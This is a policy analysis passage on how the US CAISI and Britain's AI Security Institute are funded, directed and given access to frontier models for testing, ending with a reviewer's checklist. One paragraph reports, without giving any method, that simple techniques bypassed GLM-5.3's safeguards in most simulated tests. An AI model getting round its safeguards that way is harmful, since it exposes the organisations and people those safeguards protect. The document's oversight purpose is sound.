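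The last of these, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out after the Associated Press report and is open for comment until February. Both models in the list are Chinese and open-weight. This would fit an order aimed mainly at findings about American models, which the centre can often test only with the developer's permission.

It can be reasonable to keep some results secret, since a report explaining how a model found a way into a bank's computers could help an attacker. But the centre can leave out the method and still publish a useful result. It did this for GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities it judged similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. A hospital or power company can learn something about the threat from that comparison without anyone gaining a new technique.

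### Would a larger budget have helped?

More money would not have prevented the centre's main problems in 2026. At IFP's rates, a director costs about $350,000 a year, which even a centre with a $10 million budget can afford. The centre paused publishing because it was instructed to, and a centre with 184 staff would have received the same instruction.

A larger staff also does not guarantee influence. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved a few days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, while senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had much more. Extra testers could have made CAISI's report more detailed without giving it more influence.

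The best counterargument comes from Britain, where the AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI and appears to have more influence across government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. More money probably helped the institute find them, but ministers may also have funded it generously because they already valued its advice, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

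Legislation would address the problems of control more directly. Representative Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Congress could also give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish an unclassified summary of each completed evaluation by a set deadline, unless a named official objects in writing. These rules would cost very little and would make a larger appropriation less risky for members who doubt that the money would pay for independent tests.

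A reviewer can check for this failure by asking who chooses the models, who approves publication and who appoints the director. If the answers don't match the organisation chart, the agency that receives the money may not be the one directing the work.

### Having models to test

Extra staff add little if developers don't provide models to test. Suppose the Model Testing Office employs 17 testers to run three tests on each of 12 new models a year. If developers withhold four of the models, the remaining 24 tests need only 11 people. The other six, who cost about $2.2 million a year, could test open-weight models or improve existing tests, but neither they nor new hires could test the withheld models.

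In May 2026, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, which made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised.

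The June executive order may also divert models from CAISI, because it puts other agencies in charge of classified cyber tests. Officials who budget for more cyber testers at CAISI should explain which models the testers will receive and what the NSA will already have tested. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

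Britain's 17-day loss of access to new models in autumn 2026 shows that another government can interrupt testing too. The loss came as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Politico reported that the request to withhold new models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The institute could test the released versions in the meantime, but any weakness it found was already in a model the public was using.

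A law requiring pre-release testing would make access more secure within a country, though a British law might be hard to enforce against a company that trains its models in California. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would instead put CAISI in charge of licensing independent auditors and require developers to use one. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would then need staff to check the auditors as well as staff to test models.

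### A reviewer's checklist

A finance ministry or legislative committee can ask for six figures each year and compare them with the previous year's.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money released | Amount available to the body at mid-year, divided by the amount voted for the year | Much less than half, followed by a rush of contracts |
| Posts filled | People at work, divided by funded posts, with cleared staff counted separately | The share falls as the budget rises |
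| Models tested before release | Models tested before the public could use them, divided by leading models released | Most tests are of models already on sale |
| Time from request to report | Days from receiving a model to finishing the report, and from then to publication | Testing takes longer than the access period |
| Findings published | Evaluations with a public summary, divided by evaluations completed | Only findings about foreign models appear |
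| Exercises held | Exercises in the year, and problems fixed since the last one | The same problem appears twice |

By its own count, the British institute had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, or about one a month since its launch. The count doesn't show how many models it tested before release, or how thorough the tests were. A body can raise the count by running short tests on many models, so reviewers should also ask what developers fixed as a result.

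CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how long an assessment can take. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). At that pace, a developer that gave the centre 30 days' access before release would have about a week left to fix any problems the centre found.

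The next assessment appeared 34 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. A month's delay can therefore matter to organisations that have to defend themselves. Guidance takes longer, as NIST published the findings of its May 2026 workshop on incident management in November, almost six months later.

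Exercises vary too much for their number alone to show whether a body is prepared. CISA's first AI incident exercise, in June 2024, lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Participants discussed how companies and the government would share information and work together. A discussion like that can reveal a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command. To find out whether its staff can reproduce a model's failure overnight, a body has to test them on a model under a time limit.

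Reviewers should also ask how many incidents the body can handle at once. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office examined CISA's help for operators of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. CISA had four federal employees and five contractors for threat hunting and incident response on these systems. Its officials told the auditors that this was too few to respond to significant attacks in several places at once.
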